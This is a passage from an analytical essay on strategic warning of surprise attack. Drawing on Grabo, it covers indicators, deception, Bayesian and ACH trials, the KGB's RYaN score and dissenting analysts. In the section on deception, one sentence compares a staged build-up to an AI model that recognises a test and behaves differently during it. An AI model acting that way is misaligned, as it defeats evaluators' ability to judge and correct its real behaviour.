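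Many analysts still thought the Soviet buildup fitted a show of force as well as an invasion. Grabo replies that the force met the Soviet army's own standard for an offensive against resistance, and that Moscow did not need so large a force just to put more pressure on Prague. But a government that is bluffing has a reason to make its threat look convincing, so the number of tanks on the border may not distinguish a bluff from an invasion very well. Preparations that the Czechoslovaks were unlikely to notice would distinguish them better, because a bluff gains nothing from supplies that its target cannot see.

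### Political and military signs

Grabo thinks that political and military signs each lose credibility without the other. China's propaganda over Lebanon in 1958, for example, lost credibility because no military signs accompanied it. Political signs are also harder to define than military ones. Indicator lists include long leadership meetings, which might be about a war or about unrest at home. A few weeks before the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, cabled Washington that he had felt "a subtle change in Soviet attitude" and now thought war might come suddenly. He admitted that he had no data for this. Clay had sensed something real, but his case can't show how reliable such feelings are, because textbooks are less likely to mention generals whose similar feelings came to nothing.

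Grabo writes that in normal times analysts give somewhat more weight to political signs, because their long experience of an adversary's attitudes is usually a good guide. Once relations deteriorate, they give more weight to military signs. She thinks this shift is sound because an adversary in a crisis may use politics to mislead, while an extraordinary military build-up is likely to be the best single indication of what it will do.

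The shift also makes sense in terms of odds. A mobilisation with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises the chance of an attack from 1 per cent to about 7 per cent in a calm period, but from 20 per cent to 67 per cent in a crisis. Meanwhile, friendly statements become less informative, because a government about to attack has a strong reason to make them.

Grabo's rule depends on analysts first recognising the crisis, which an attacker can try to prevent by keeping politics calm. For about two weeks before it invaded the South in 1950, North Korea issued peace proposals calling for a single national election.

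In 1968 the crisis over Czechoslovakia was obvious, but analysts disagreed about what Moscow would risk. Those who doubted that it would invade thought an invasion would damage Soviet relations with the United States and with communist parties in the West. A study by the CIA (1970) later concluded that Moscow did suffer political damage, but almost certainly less than it had been prepared to accept. The doubters foresaw the damage but wrongly assumed it would deter Soviet leaders. Grabo believes that warning has failed more often because analysts misjudged politics in this way than because they lacked military evidence.

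### What nobody has seen

Intelligence reports often say "we have no evidence that" something has occurred, which blurs the difference between a true negative indication and missing information.

For example, an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent and knows that the attacker would have to move missiles to the front first. If collectors would notice such a move nine times out of ten and they report none, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. If they would notice it only one time in ten, the same lack of reports lowers the chance only to about 18 per cent. An official who reads that there is no evidence of missiles moving can't tell which case applies.

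Grabo advises analysts to avoid the phrase when they had little chance of getting the evidence. She also suggests listing what might have happened without their being able to tell. This makes reports longer and less reassuring, but it lets officials see how much of the apparent calm depends on what collectors can observe.

The closing of the Berlin sector border in 1961 shows how misleading the visible evidence can be. That summer, large numbers of East Germans were leaving by crossing from East to West Berlin. The available evidence pointed to controls on travel into the city from the rest of East Germany. Instead, at about three in the morning on 13 August, the East Germans and Soviets sealed the border inside the city and began to build the Berlin Wall.

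That April, the American *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–61* (1961) had concluded that the number and variety of indications of a Soviet attack on the United States would depend partly on the scale and pace of the preparations. The same reasoning applies to Berlin. Closing a border inside a city takes far fewer troops than invading a country, and Grabo reports that the Soviets largely managed to conceal the deployments. Even analysts who suspected a closure should therefore have expected to see little sign of it. The evidence they had was a reason to consider travel controls likely, but hardly a reason to rule out a closure.

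Analysts made a similar inference in 1969, when Soviet and Chinese forces clashed on their border. Grabo recalls that the crisis seemed less serious than the one over Czechoslovakia, partly because analysts were getting fewer reports about critical decisions in Moscow. The two countries avoided a major war, but the comparison was weaker than it looked. Five governments had to plan the invasion of Czechoslovakia together, and many people knew roughly what was coming. A Soviet decision about China need not have involved any allies, so fewer reports would have leaked even if Moscow had decided to attack.

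### The lull before an attack

Evidence of a coming attack may become less clear as the attack approaches, though officials often expect the opposite. An army has to start its large troop movements and supply deliveries weeks or months ahead. Once these are nearly complete, the remaining preparations are mostly staff conferences, inspections, issuing ammunition and giving final orders, which involve little visible activity. The troops can then move to their starting positions at night and in radio silence.

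A real alert can also make an army look less active than usual, because commanders cancel routine training and recall units to their bases. Grabo therefore distrusts reports that things look quiet. Indicator lists include both unusually heavy training and a sudden halt to training. She sees no contradiction, because armies may train intensively for months or years before a war and then stop shortly before it begins.

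New reports become scarcer once a buildup is complete, but they would also become scarcer if the danger were passing. To tell which is happening, analysts have to check whether the troops already in place are starting to go home, as they should if the danger is over. If the troops are staying, the threat is as great as it was when the daily reports were full of their arrivals.

American analysts faced this problem in August 1968. At the start of the month the Soviet deployments seemed largely complete, and US intelligence concluded that the forces were highly ready to invade. Moscow then reached a fragile agreement with Prague. Grabo writes that intelligence assessments almost immediately put less stress on the Soviet ability to invade, although that ability was still growing. On 10 August Moscow announced the end of a supply exercise, and the Warsaw Pact announced the start of a communications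 exercise. *From Spring Part Two* records that David McManis, the deputy chief of the White House Situation Room, and Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, were convinced that an invasion was imminent but felt they had too little information to predict the date.

They were probably right not to guess. Grabo cites figures on 162 military operations with a planned date. About 44 per cent started late and 5 per cent started early. At those rates, an analyst who knows the planned date of a possible attack and thinks the attack is 50 per cent likely should still think it about 30 per cent likely if the date passes without one. The new date may change too. In 1916 the Germans postponed their offensive at Verdun nine times because of the weather.

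Grabo concludes that strategic warning should forecast whether an attack is probable and leave its timing open. American intelligence partly met that standard in 1968. It clearly reported that the Soviets could invade but put off judging whether they would, apparently hoping for more definite evidence. Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warning outcomes range from full success to complete failure, and this case belongs somewhere in the middle.

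### Explanations that the adversary supplies

An attacker who cannot hide a build-up can offer an innocent reason for it. Intelligence officers call this a cover story, and the most common one throughout history has been that the troops are on manoeuvres. In the summer of 1968 the Soviet Union announced a series of exercises in and around Czechoslovakia and published an elaborate scenario for the one involving supply troops. According to Grabo, its forces held no real exercises all summer. Western intelligence had long expected Moscow to use this trick, but many American reports repeated the Soviet descriptions as fact, and so did some studies written after the invasion.

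Egypt's cover in 1973 was harder to see through because its army really had held exercises along the canal and gone home afterwards. Each exercise made the next seem more normal. As in the worked example of the five anomalies, a build-up is less alarming when large exercises are common, so an adversary can reduce suspicion by rehearsing often, without lying. It need not intend to deceive, since an army that plans to cross a canal has to practise.

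Attackers can also plant negative indications. Israel gave several thousand soldiers leave over the weekend before it attacked Egypt in June 1967, and its defence minister, Moshe Dayan, said that it would rely on diplomacy for the time being. An observer who saw the soldiers would have been right that they were on leave but wrong to conclude that war was unlikely. The observer needed to ask whether Israel could attack without them.

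Even a genuine secret document can mislead. On 5 November 1941 the Japanese navy issued a war plan that accurately described the coming attacks on the Philippines and south-east Asia. It left out the attack on Pearl Harbor, which commanders discussed only by word of mouth. If American spies had stolen the plan, it would have strengthened the American belief that Japan intended to attack to the south.

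Grabo takes this example from Barton Whaley, whose study of deception in war found that deceivers nearly always succeed, even against opponents who are skilled at deception themselves. This finding may be too pessimistic, because historians depend on memoirs and war records, and successful operations are more likely to be remembered. But Whaley's explanation, that the best deceptions reinforce what their victims already believe, is convincing.

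This also makes deception hard to identify afterwards. Grabo took part in a review of the Czechoslovak case in which analysts from several agencies could not agree on whether the Soviet Union had tried to deceive them. She thought that it had, but that the analysts had mostly deceived themselves.

### Whether suspicion of deception can be tested

One objection to allowing for deception, or to habitual suspicion in general, is that it can make a theory impossible to refute. Grabo partly recognises this problem, noting that countering deception means rejecting a whole body of apparently reliable indications or taking them to mean the opposite. She doubts that probability methods make this any easier.

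If an attacker would announce an exercise just as often as a peaceful government would, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even an analyst who suspects an attack should ignore it. Proof that the announced exercise is not taking place, for example, would be evidence of an attack, because a peaceful government has much less reason to invent one.

How much analysts suspect deception should also depend on the circumstances. Grabo observes that governments rarely attempt elaborate deception in peacetime, because a country that lies constantly soon loses its credibility. She expects it when a government has a lot at stake and is mobilising its forces. In ordinary times, analysts can usually take a quiet border at face value.

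Another reply to the objection is that some actions are impractical to fake. A government can easily deny its plans or offer to negotiate. But it cannot send away the troops and equipment it needs for an attack without delaying it, so a real withdrawal should reassure even an analyst who assumes that every official statement is a lie. Nor can it assemble 20 fully supplied divisions just by announcing them. Grabo's advice for seeing through deception is to "keep your eyes on the hardware".

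Relying on indicators that are hard to fake works only if analysts can observe them directly. An aircraft carrier is hard to fake, but in 1941 Japan needed only a few radio operators to make its carriers seem to be in home waters. Armies have also used dummy equipment and false radio networks to mislead observers. An adversary who knows what analysts are watching can stage it for them, much as an AI model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Deception is harder when analysts have a second source of a different kind, such as a photograph to compare with a radio bearing.

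Real forces also do not prove that a government intends to use them, since it may be willing to pay for a convincing threat. Grabo says the odds are high that military action will follow a massive build-up, but she does not count the build-ups that ended peacefully. In her own example, Soviet forces on the Chinese border grew over several years without a major war, so size alone is not enough to predict one. She distinguishes that build-up from the one against Czechoslovakia by its slow pace.

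People who expect peace can also make their theory impossible to refute. Grabo describes analysts who argued that an adversary must be bluffing because it was preparing far more than it needed for an attack. By that reasoning, analysts can dismiss a small force as unable to attack and a very large one as a bluff. Grabo calls this "inverse reasoning" and considers it fatal to warning.

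## Combining indicators into a score or treating disagreement as the warning

After analysts weigh the indications individually, they still have to combine them. Most do this in their heads. Since the 1960s, intelligence agencies have tried formal methods, including Bayes' theorem and a table of evidence for and against each hypothesis, and the KGB built a computer model that produced a single number. Another idea is to leave conflicting indicators uncombined and treat the conflict itself as a warning.

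### The CIA's trials of Bayes' theorem

The CIA began studying Bayesian methods of warning in 1967. In *A Theorem for Prediction*, an early article about this work, Zlotnick observed that evidence seldom proves a hypothesis and usually only makes it more or less probable. In the CIA's procedure, analysts gave their starting odds once and then judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item of evidence. A machine multiplied the odds by these ratios. Some psychologists had found that people judge single items of evidence better than they sum up a large body of it.

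One way to test the method was to replay old crises. In the Cuban reconstruction that Grabo cites, the odds went from more than 3 to 1 against missiles to even in about three weeks. The evidence from those weeks therefore had a combined likelihood ratio of a little over 3. The starting odds agreed with the official estimate of the time. The method never produced a positive forecast, but it showed the danger rising steadily. Grabo doubts that a better forecast would have changed American policy, because President Kennedy could not have confronted the Soviet Union without proof. Even so, the rising odds might have been a good reason to look for proof sooner.

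The Cuban case also shows how hard it can be to choose the ratios. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, considers Kennedy's public warnings against putting missiles in Cuba. An analyst might raise the odds of missiles, reasoning that Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if missiles were on their way. But Kennedy hoped to deter the Soviets, so the warnings might have made missiles less likely. Zlotnick suggests that the analyst find the likelihood ratio by imagining that the odds were even before the warnings and asking what they would be afterwards.

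Evidence goes out of date. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders gave assurances that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Even an analyst who believed these assurances should have given them less weight each month, since governments change their minds. A machine that stores the original weight will keep using it until someone corrects it.

In Zlotnick's most useful example, a large country threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. "No invasion" can mean that the large country will leave its neighbour alone or that it will apply strong pressure without invading. After weeks of threats, only the second is still plausible. Troop movements are about as likely with pressure as with an invasion, so the analyst gives them a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the odds of invasion hardly change.

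This reasoning is sound only if the analyst has already raised the odds of invasion because of the threats. Suppose the chances were originally 5 per cent for an invasion, 15 per cent for pressure and 80 per cent for calm. If the threats and troop movements rule out calm but fit the other two equally well, the chance of invasion rises to 5 in 20, or 25 per cent. An analyst who redefines "no invasion" as "pressure" and leaves the estimate at 5 per cent has unknowingly explained away the evidence.

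The CIA also tried the method on a live crisis. In August 1969 several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack on China within a month. Fisk describes in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* how six senior analysts from six CIA offices then estimated the chance of an attack on China's nuclear programme in September. Their starting estimates ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. Every week they gave a new direct estimate. They also listed the events that had influenced them, such as the absence of any call-up of Soviet reservists, and judged how likely each event on the combined list would be if an attack were coming and if it were not. A version of Bayes' theorem turned these judgements into a second estimate.

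No attack came. The Bayesian estimates were always lower than the direct ones for five of the six analysts, and always higher for the analyst who had started at 85 per cent. Fisk counts the five as successes for the method, but in a quiet month a method that responded too slowly to signs of danger would have done just as well, and an answer of "zero" every week would have been more accurate than any of the estimates.

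The trial was more useful for showing why the analysts disagreed. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, visited Peking in September, the analyst who had started at 85 per cent treated the visit as irrelevant, while another considered it a strong sign that there would be no war. Before the trial, analysts had accused one another of ignoring crucial facts, and nobody could check because no one had recorded who had considered what.

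Between 1974 and 1976, the CIA's Office of Political Research used the method for regular reports on possible wars in Vietnam, between the Soviet Union and China, and between Israel and its neighbours. Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* gives an example in which an Israeli minister says that the country's economic situation is one of war and scarcity. An analyst has put the chance of an Israeli offensive against Syria at 10 per cent. The analyst judges that the minister would say this in 99 per cent of cases before an offensive and in 80 per cent of cases otherwise, so the estimated chance of an offensive rises to 12 per cent.

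That adjustment is sensible for one remark. But if ten officials made similar remarks and the analyst counted each separately, the chance would rise to about 48 per cent, even if all ten were repeating the same government line. Schweitzer's office asked analysts to rate only one item from any overlapping group. It also sometimes asked how likely it was that *only* the listed events would have occurred, because otherwise the calculation left out everything that had not happened.

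Some analysts adjusted their ratios to get the result they wanted. Schweitzer calls this rare and says the office largely stopped it by removing names from the Bayesian charts. The office gave analysts a separate chart, with their names on it, for recording their hunches.

The reports correctly predicted that nothing would happen, and Schweitzer says the Bayesian figures moved towards peace sooner than the analysts' judgements. He admits that the method's predictive value would be hard to judge until one of the feared wars broke out. Zlotnick had foreseen that the CIA would need a great many trials to collect a few useful ones, because the situation next week is usually much the same as today and nobody can choose in advance the crises that will end in surprise.

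### Whether to warn or wait

An official who has estimated the probability of an attack must still decide when to act, and Blum and Paté-Cornell include that decision in their model of the days before Pearl Harbor. The first part of the model covers where the Japanese carriers might have been ordered to go and how urgently, and the second covers how soon they could arrive. The third revises both estimates as signals come in, and the fourth compares the consequences of warning now with those of waiting.

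The model divides the Pacific into triangles with sides of 648 nautical miles, the distance the carriers could cover in a day. Blum and Paté-Cornell used American planning documents from 1941 to estimate a chance of about 86 per cent that the carriers' target was Manila Bay and about 10 per cent that it was Oahu, where Pearl Harbor lies. From 27 November, the model treats each 12 hours of radio silence as a signal. Blum and Paté-Cornell judged silence 80 per cent likely if the carriers were in home waters or in open ocean away from any target, 50 per cent near most of the possible targets, and 20 per cent near Japan's central Pacific islands, where the Americans expected plenty of radio traffic.

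These silences were not independent, because the same two American stations reported them all. If neither station could pick up the carriers, every silence was worthless as evidence. The model therefore treats each station's reliability as another unknown. It gives the station in Hawaii a 70 per cent chance of working and the one in the Philippines a 90 per cent chance, which leaves a 3 per cent chance that neither worked.

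Even that small chance matters. Suppose that the carriers stay in one place and that broken stations always report silence. One silent half-day is 3.6 times as probable if the carriers are in home waters as if they are near the central Pacific islands. Three in a row are about 14 times as probable, whereas an analyst who treated the half-days as independent would get 64. After ten, the ratio falls to about 4.5, while the same analyst would get more than a million. The ratio falls because so long a silence would be unusual even in home waters and starts to suggest that the stations are broken.

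When the analyst's opinion of a source changes, the model also reweighs all of that source's earlier reports. This makes the calculations much harder, but it is the right way to treat indications that could all be wrong for the same reason.

The decision to warn depends on the consequences of alerting now or waiting. Waiting gives the analyst more information and, in the model, makes an alert slightly less harmful, because American commanders wanted to put off war while they strengthened their forces. But the fleet at Pearl Harbor needed about two days' notice, so a warning that came too late would be useless. In the model, the best day for an alert on Oahu is 2 December, five days before the attack. The estimated chance of an attack there was then too small to show on the paper's graph. Even on 6 December, the estimated chance of one in the next seven days was only 2.5 per cent.

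The model leads to a warning at such a small chance of attack because Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed that an alert would do one hundred-thousandth as much harm as an attack without warning. They could not find out how commanders had weighed either harm, and say their only basis for these figures is their own sense of history. If sending the fleet to sea had done even a hundredth as much harm as the attack, the model's 5 December estimate of a half per cent chance of attack within four days would not have justified it. The date of the alert is therefore weak evidence that analysts using the method in 1941 would have warned in time.

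The model also assumes that war will come eventually, so an alert can be premature but never false. That was reasonable in late November 1941, but most warning offices watch countries that may never attack. Blum and Paté-Cornell stress that the calculation cannot show that its starting probabilities are wrong. It needed about 14,000 probability judgements, most produced automatically by simple rules, and still rated Manila Bay a much more likely target than Oahu.

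### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Many analysts now learn a method that avoids this arithmetic, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. After removing items that do not help distinguish between the hypotheses, the analyst chooses the one with the least evidence against it, without counting the evidence in favour.

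ACH requires analysts to write down more than one explanation, which would have been useful in Israel in October 1973. But its scoring rule can reward a vague explanation. "It is some kind of drill" conflicts with little of the evidence, so it would score well despite predicting very little. Bayes' theorem would favour a hypothesis that made the evidence more probable. ACH also has no step for prior odds, so an analyst can give a rare event and a common one the same starting probability without noticing.

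Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to be trained in ACH and use it, while the others worked however they liked. Each analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. The analysts had 12 facts about the man, such as his language and whether he had a job, and knew how common each was in every tribe. If the facts were independent, Bayes' theorem gave a 46 per cent chance that he belonged to the third tribe and a 31 per cent chance that he belonged to the largest.

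| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well each fact distinguished between the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Checked how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier scoring | 64% | 100% |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |

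ACH made the analysts more careful in some respects, but hardly more likely to find the right answer. Random guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. The 100 per cent figure covers only the 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning the researchers could follow. All 50 analysts also estimated a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100 per cent, but the average total was 177 per cent with ACH and 154 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Adjusting each analyst's estimates to add up to 100 per cent removed about a third of the average error.

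Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis, so the experiment is a better test of ACH training than of the method as Heuer designed it. The problem was also unusually tidy and supplied every hypothesis, so the experiment could not show whether ACH helps people think of new ones. Dhami and colleagues reply that they see no reason to expect a method that failed on an easy problem to work on a harder one with unreliable sources and little time.

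In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) gave 227 people evidence that varied in reliability, to make the problem more realistic. ACH still did not make their probabilities more consistent. Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier study of 24 people, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias in those with no experience of analysis but not in those with some, partly because the experienced group was less biased to start with. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) examined six experiments and concluded that ACH as a whole had little or no benefit and might do harm, although parts of it might help.

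ACH may still be useful as a record of what analysts considered, much like the lists in the CIA's 1969 trial, but the experiments give no good reason to trust its scores.

### The KGB's composite score

The KGB's RYaN programme, named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", began in 1981. Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, feared that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear strike, and Soviet civilian and military intelligence set out to detect any preparations.

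One part of the effort was a computer model that combined many indicators into a single composite score. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes the model. The model compared the overall power of the Soviet Union with that of the United States, which the programmers set at 100. It used about 40,000 weighted items, based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had been decisive in the Second World War. The programmers considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and preferred 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

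This score was a poor measure of whether an attack was coming. If the Soviet economy grew more slowly than the American one, the score would fall even if the United States had made no preparations. Factors that had decided a long war in the 1940s were a doubtful guide to a nuclear strike that might last less than an hour. And since the model reported only one number, a leader who saw 45 could not tell whether it reflected missiles or steel production. Anyone who designs a composite score, including the warning levels proposed for AI, has to make similar choices about what to count and how much weight to give it.

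KGB officers abroad also had lists of things to watch. In February 1983 Moscow instructed its London officers to look for activity such as unusual numbers of lit windows and parked cars at government buildings. It also told them to watch for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are not paid. A later version of the list, which the KGB shared with East Germany in 1984, had 292 indicators.

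Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming details because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow then became more alarmed. If his account is right, reports of lit windows reflected the instructions more than British intentions, and they would have arrived whether or not an attack was coming. Their likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and adding more of them to a total would have made the total look better supported while adding little evidence.

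In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put some of its nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. American intelligence concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not really think war was near. The Advisory Board's review found that such estimates had been overconfident and that at least some Soviet leaders had probably been genuinely afraid. The Board wrote that the United States might unintentionally have put relations "on a hair trigger".

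Historians still disagree about how serious the scare was. Simon Miles argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that Soviet leaders did not fear an imminent attack. There is also no good evidence that the computer score caused the alert. RYaN is a better example of a warning system producing much of its own evidence than of a score nearly causing a war.

### The case for treating disagreement as a warning

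A composite score can hide disagreement. A middling score might mean that every indicator is slightly worrying, or that half are very worrying and half are normal. One could argue that the second case is more dangerous, because indicators normally move together when they reflect the same situation, and an attacker who is hiding preparations can suppress some indicators but not others. Disagreement would then be evidence of an attack, whatever the average score.

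Treating disagreement as the warning has some appeal because indicators conflicted before past surprise attacks. In 1941 ships heading south produced plenty of radio traffic while the carriers were silent. In 1950 North Korea issued peace proposals while its army prepared to invade. In 1973 Egyptian officers talked as if they were on an exercise while the Soviet Union evacuated its advisers' families.

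But many indicators do not normally move together. An army that sends several divisions to the border should also send fuel and ammunition, so it would be odd to see one without the other. Troop training and newspaper propaganda have no such link. Long lists make some disagreement almost inevitable. If an office watches 100 unrelated indicators and each has a 2 per cent chance of looking alarming in an ordinary week, at least one will look alarming, and so conflict with others, in about 87 per cent of ordinary weeks.

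Innocent causes, like concealment, affect some indicators more than others. An exercise makes military indicators look worse and need not affect diplomacy. A quarrel between governments can make diplomatic indicators look worse without affecting military ones, and a faulty source can make one indicator disagree with all the others. In September 1969 the Soviet premier went to Peking for talks while some CIA analysts still thought a Soviet attack on China was a serious possibility, and no attack followed.

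Disagreement among indicators is also an unreliable substitute for their general level of alarm. If 10 of 20 indicators are alarming, disagreement is at its maximum. If all 20 become alarming, the disagreement disappears, and an office that watched only for disagreement would relax even though the danger has presumably increased.

The value of disagreement as a warning depends on how much more common it is before attacks than at other times. Suppose it appears before 90 per cent of attacks and the chance of an attack in a given month is 2 per cent. If disagreement also appears in 60 per cent of quiet months, its likelihood ratio is 1.5, and seeing it raises the chance of an attack only to about 3 per cent. If it appears in 5 per cent of quiet months, the ratio is 18 and the chance rises to about 27 per cent. The three historical examples cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

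The argument for treating disagreement as a warning is more convincing when it is limited to specific pairs of indicators that a peaceful government has little reason to produce together, such as an announcement that an exercise is over and troops still at the border. Analysts could list these pairs in advance and treat each pair as a single indicator with its own likelihood ratio.

Disagreement can also justify collecting more information even when it doesn't justify a warning. If the alarming half of the evidence would justify an alert and the reassuring half would not, finding out which half is wrong could change the decision. This is true even if disagreement is just as common in peacetime.

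### What the case studies leave out

Most studies of surprise attack start with an attack and work backwards through the evidence. They can show how often indicators disagreed before attacks, but not how often they disagreed when no attack followed, and both are needed to calculate the likelihood ratio. Files from a few hundred uneventful months might contain just as many contradictions as the files on Pearl Harbor, Korea and the Yom Kippur War. If so, contradictory evidence would not be a reliable sign of war.

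The selection also distorts the figure for attacks. An attack usually counts as a surprise because something persuaded the victim that it was not coming, so a study of surprises will almost always find indicators that disagreed. Such a study is much less likely to include attacks that everybody saw coming, with nearly all the indicators pointing the same way.

To settle the question, researchers would need a sample of crises or months chosen without regard to whether they ended in an attack. They would have to define disagreement first, for example as at least three alarming military indicators while the political ones were normal. People who did not know the outcome would then code each case using only the reports available at the time. The researchers could compare how often disagreement came before an attack with how often it did not. They would also have to check whether disagreement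 predicted attacks better than a simple count of alarming indicators.

The Watch Committee's reports could be a good place to start. Weekly meetings over 25 years would have produced roughly 1,300 reports, nearly all written when no major attack was about to happen. The CIA's Bayesian reports from the 1970s would add a smaller set in which analysts had already rated each item. Attacks would still be scarce. If they followed 2 per cent of crisis months, a sample of 1,000 crisis months would include only about 20 attacks. If disagreement had come before 16 of them, the true share of attacks preceded by disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 90 per cent.

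Some of the cases without an attack would be misleading too. Grabo points out that a warning may allow a government to prevent an attack, after which people may say there was never any threat. Counting such a case as a false alarm would underestimate the value of the indicators. Researchers would therefore need to record what the threatened government did after each warning, and analyse the cases where it acted separately from the rest.

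## Dissenting analysts and false alarms

When indicators conflict, analysts usually disagree too. One specialist counts tanks while another reads speeches, and each trusts the evidence they know best. Even analysts who read the same reports can reach different conclusions if they start from different prior odds, as the six in the CIA's 1969 trial did. The agencies then usually meet to turn these opinions into an estimate for officials and agree on its wording.

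Such a meeting can hide a disagreement among analysts. Suppose four agencies each have ten analysts working on a crisis, and three of the ten in each agency expect an attack. Each agency reports its majority view, so all four say they expect no attack. The estimate is unanimous although 12 of the 40 analysts reject it. An agency that disagrees with the others can add a dissenting footnote, but Grabo found that the dissenters were usually a minority inside every agency, so no agency had a reason to write one.

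Vague wording has a similar effect. Grabo gives the example "It is possible that the adversary is considering an attack", which analysts can accept whether or not they expect one. Averaging estimates also hides disagreement. If three analysts put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent and three put it at 65 per cent, the average is 35 per cent, which none of them believes. An official who sees only that figure cannot tell that the analysts are divided, perhaps over a single question that another photograph could settle.

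The Israeli review of 5 October 1973 concealed a division of this kind. The day before, the Americans had issued their own agreed estimate, the interagency Watch Report. They judged that a major Arab-Israeli war "remains unlikely for the immediate future", but that the Syrian build-up had slightly increased the risk of local fighting (quoted in Marchio, 2023, *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis*).

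Analysts have good reasons to seek agreement, since discussion sometimes resolves a difference and an official who has to act gains little from hearing only that the experts are split. Grabo accepts that the agreed view is probably right more often than not, "perhaps far more often than not". She objects to agreement that hides a real dispute, because officials then can't ask for the dissenters' reasons. An estimate could give a best judgement and state how many specialists reject it and which evidence is in dispute.

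### Whether the minority is usually right

Grabo also makes the stronger claim that the most accurate judgements in crises have often come from a minority. She recalls someone pointing out at a meeting that analysts using indicators had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack and the Chinese intervention of 1950. A newcomer replied, "you couldn't have done a very good job, because no one believed you".

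A minority of analysts can correctly predict most attacks even if most of its warnings are wrong and forgotten. Suppose that 5 of every 100 crises end in an attack, and that the minority predicts an attack in 4 of those 5 crises and in 38 of the other 95. A historian who studies only the five attacks will find that the minority was right four times and may conclude that officials should have believed it. But 38 of its 42 warnings were false, so an official who hears such a warning should raise the estimated chance of an attack from 5 per cent to about 10 per cent.

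If the minority had predicted an attack in only 5 per cent of the crises that ended without one, its warning would raise the chance of an attack to about 46 per cent. Nobody knows the real rate, and Grabo does not say how many minority warnings were wrong. An agency could find out by recording every dissent, including the mistaken ones.

Her evidence therefore supports listening to minority views more than believing them. She asks only for an adequate hearing, and only for analysts who have worked on earlier warning problems and know all the current information. The dissenter's evidence also matters. General Clay had only a feeling about the Soviets in 1948, while Lieutenant Siman-Tov's second memorandum in 1973 cited activity that did not fit an exercise. His superiors could have checked that activity without deciding whether he was a better judge of Egypt than the head of Military Intelligence.

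### The cost of false alarms

Acting on more minority warnings would produce more alarms, and alarms can be expensive. In spring 1973, Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in May. Zeira thought an attack unlikely, but Elazar, the chief of staff, took the reports more seriously. The army raised its alert level, called up some reservists and hurried to form and equip new units. These preparations, code-named Blue-White, continued until August and cost millions of dollars. No attack came, and Zeira appeared to have been right.

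People still disagree about how the May alert affected Israel's readiness in October. One view is that its expense, and Zeira's apparent success, made Israel's leaders slower to mobilise when similar signs returned. Sadat encouraged this view in his memoirs, where he wrote that he had never intended to attack in May and had staged the preparations as a deception. Other accounts hold that Egypt seriously considered attacking that spring and postponed the attack, in which case the reports were accurate when Israel received them. The alert also had some benefit, because the new units and equipment were available in October.

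Zeira's success in May should not have given anyone much confidence in him, since an analyst who always predicted peace would have been right too. There was better reason to lower trust in the sources of the May warning, but only up to a point. Suppose analysts think a source is equally likely to be careful or careless. Both kinds warn before 90 per cent of attacks, but a careful source also warns in 5 per cent of quiet months and a careless one in 40 per cent. The first warning has a likelihood ratio of 4. If it proves false, the odds are 8 to 1 that the source is careless, and the next warning has a ratio of about 2.5, so analysts should still take it into account. If the adversary really had planned an attack and then postponed it, analysts have much less reason to lower their trust in the source.

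Handel (1977), in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, concluded that a vulnerable country such as Israel should mobilise whenever it is in doubt, even at a very high cost, and should not relax when it has to mobilise often. This rule can be justified if a surprise would do much more harm than a needless call-up. If it would do 50 times as much, and the call-up would prevent all of that harm, the government should mobilise whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 2 per cent. But a country with hostile neighbours might face that chance for much of the year, and its reservists are also needed to run the economy. Handel's rule is easier to follow if the government can take smaller steps, such as the partial call-up that the Agranat Commission thought Elazar should have recommended.

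An earlier failure can also cause an alarm, even when there is little new evidence. After the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, many of the American officials who had been most surprised became the most worried that it would invade Romania too. Grabo quotes one senior intelligence official's view that the agencies had been wrong not to take the "worst case" view of Czechoslovakia and now had to take that view of Romania. Yet there was almost no sign of a Soviet build-up on the Romanian border, and no indication that Soviet troops were entering Bulgaria or that more were moving into Hungary. Warning specialists, who usually complained that nobody listened to them, were sometimes trying to calm others down.

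The officials had some reason to worry more. Moscow had just shown that it would invade an ally, and Romania's leader had publicly condemned the invasion. But analysts had seen forces gather around Czechoslovakia, so they could expect to see a similar build-up around Romania before an invasion there. They saw none. This was a true negative indication and should have removed most of the extra worry, but the concern lasted for some time. Grabo thinks that if officials had been as receptive before the invasion of Czechoslovakia, intelligence agencies would have issued much firmer judgements about it.

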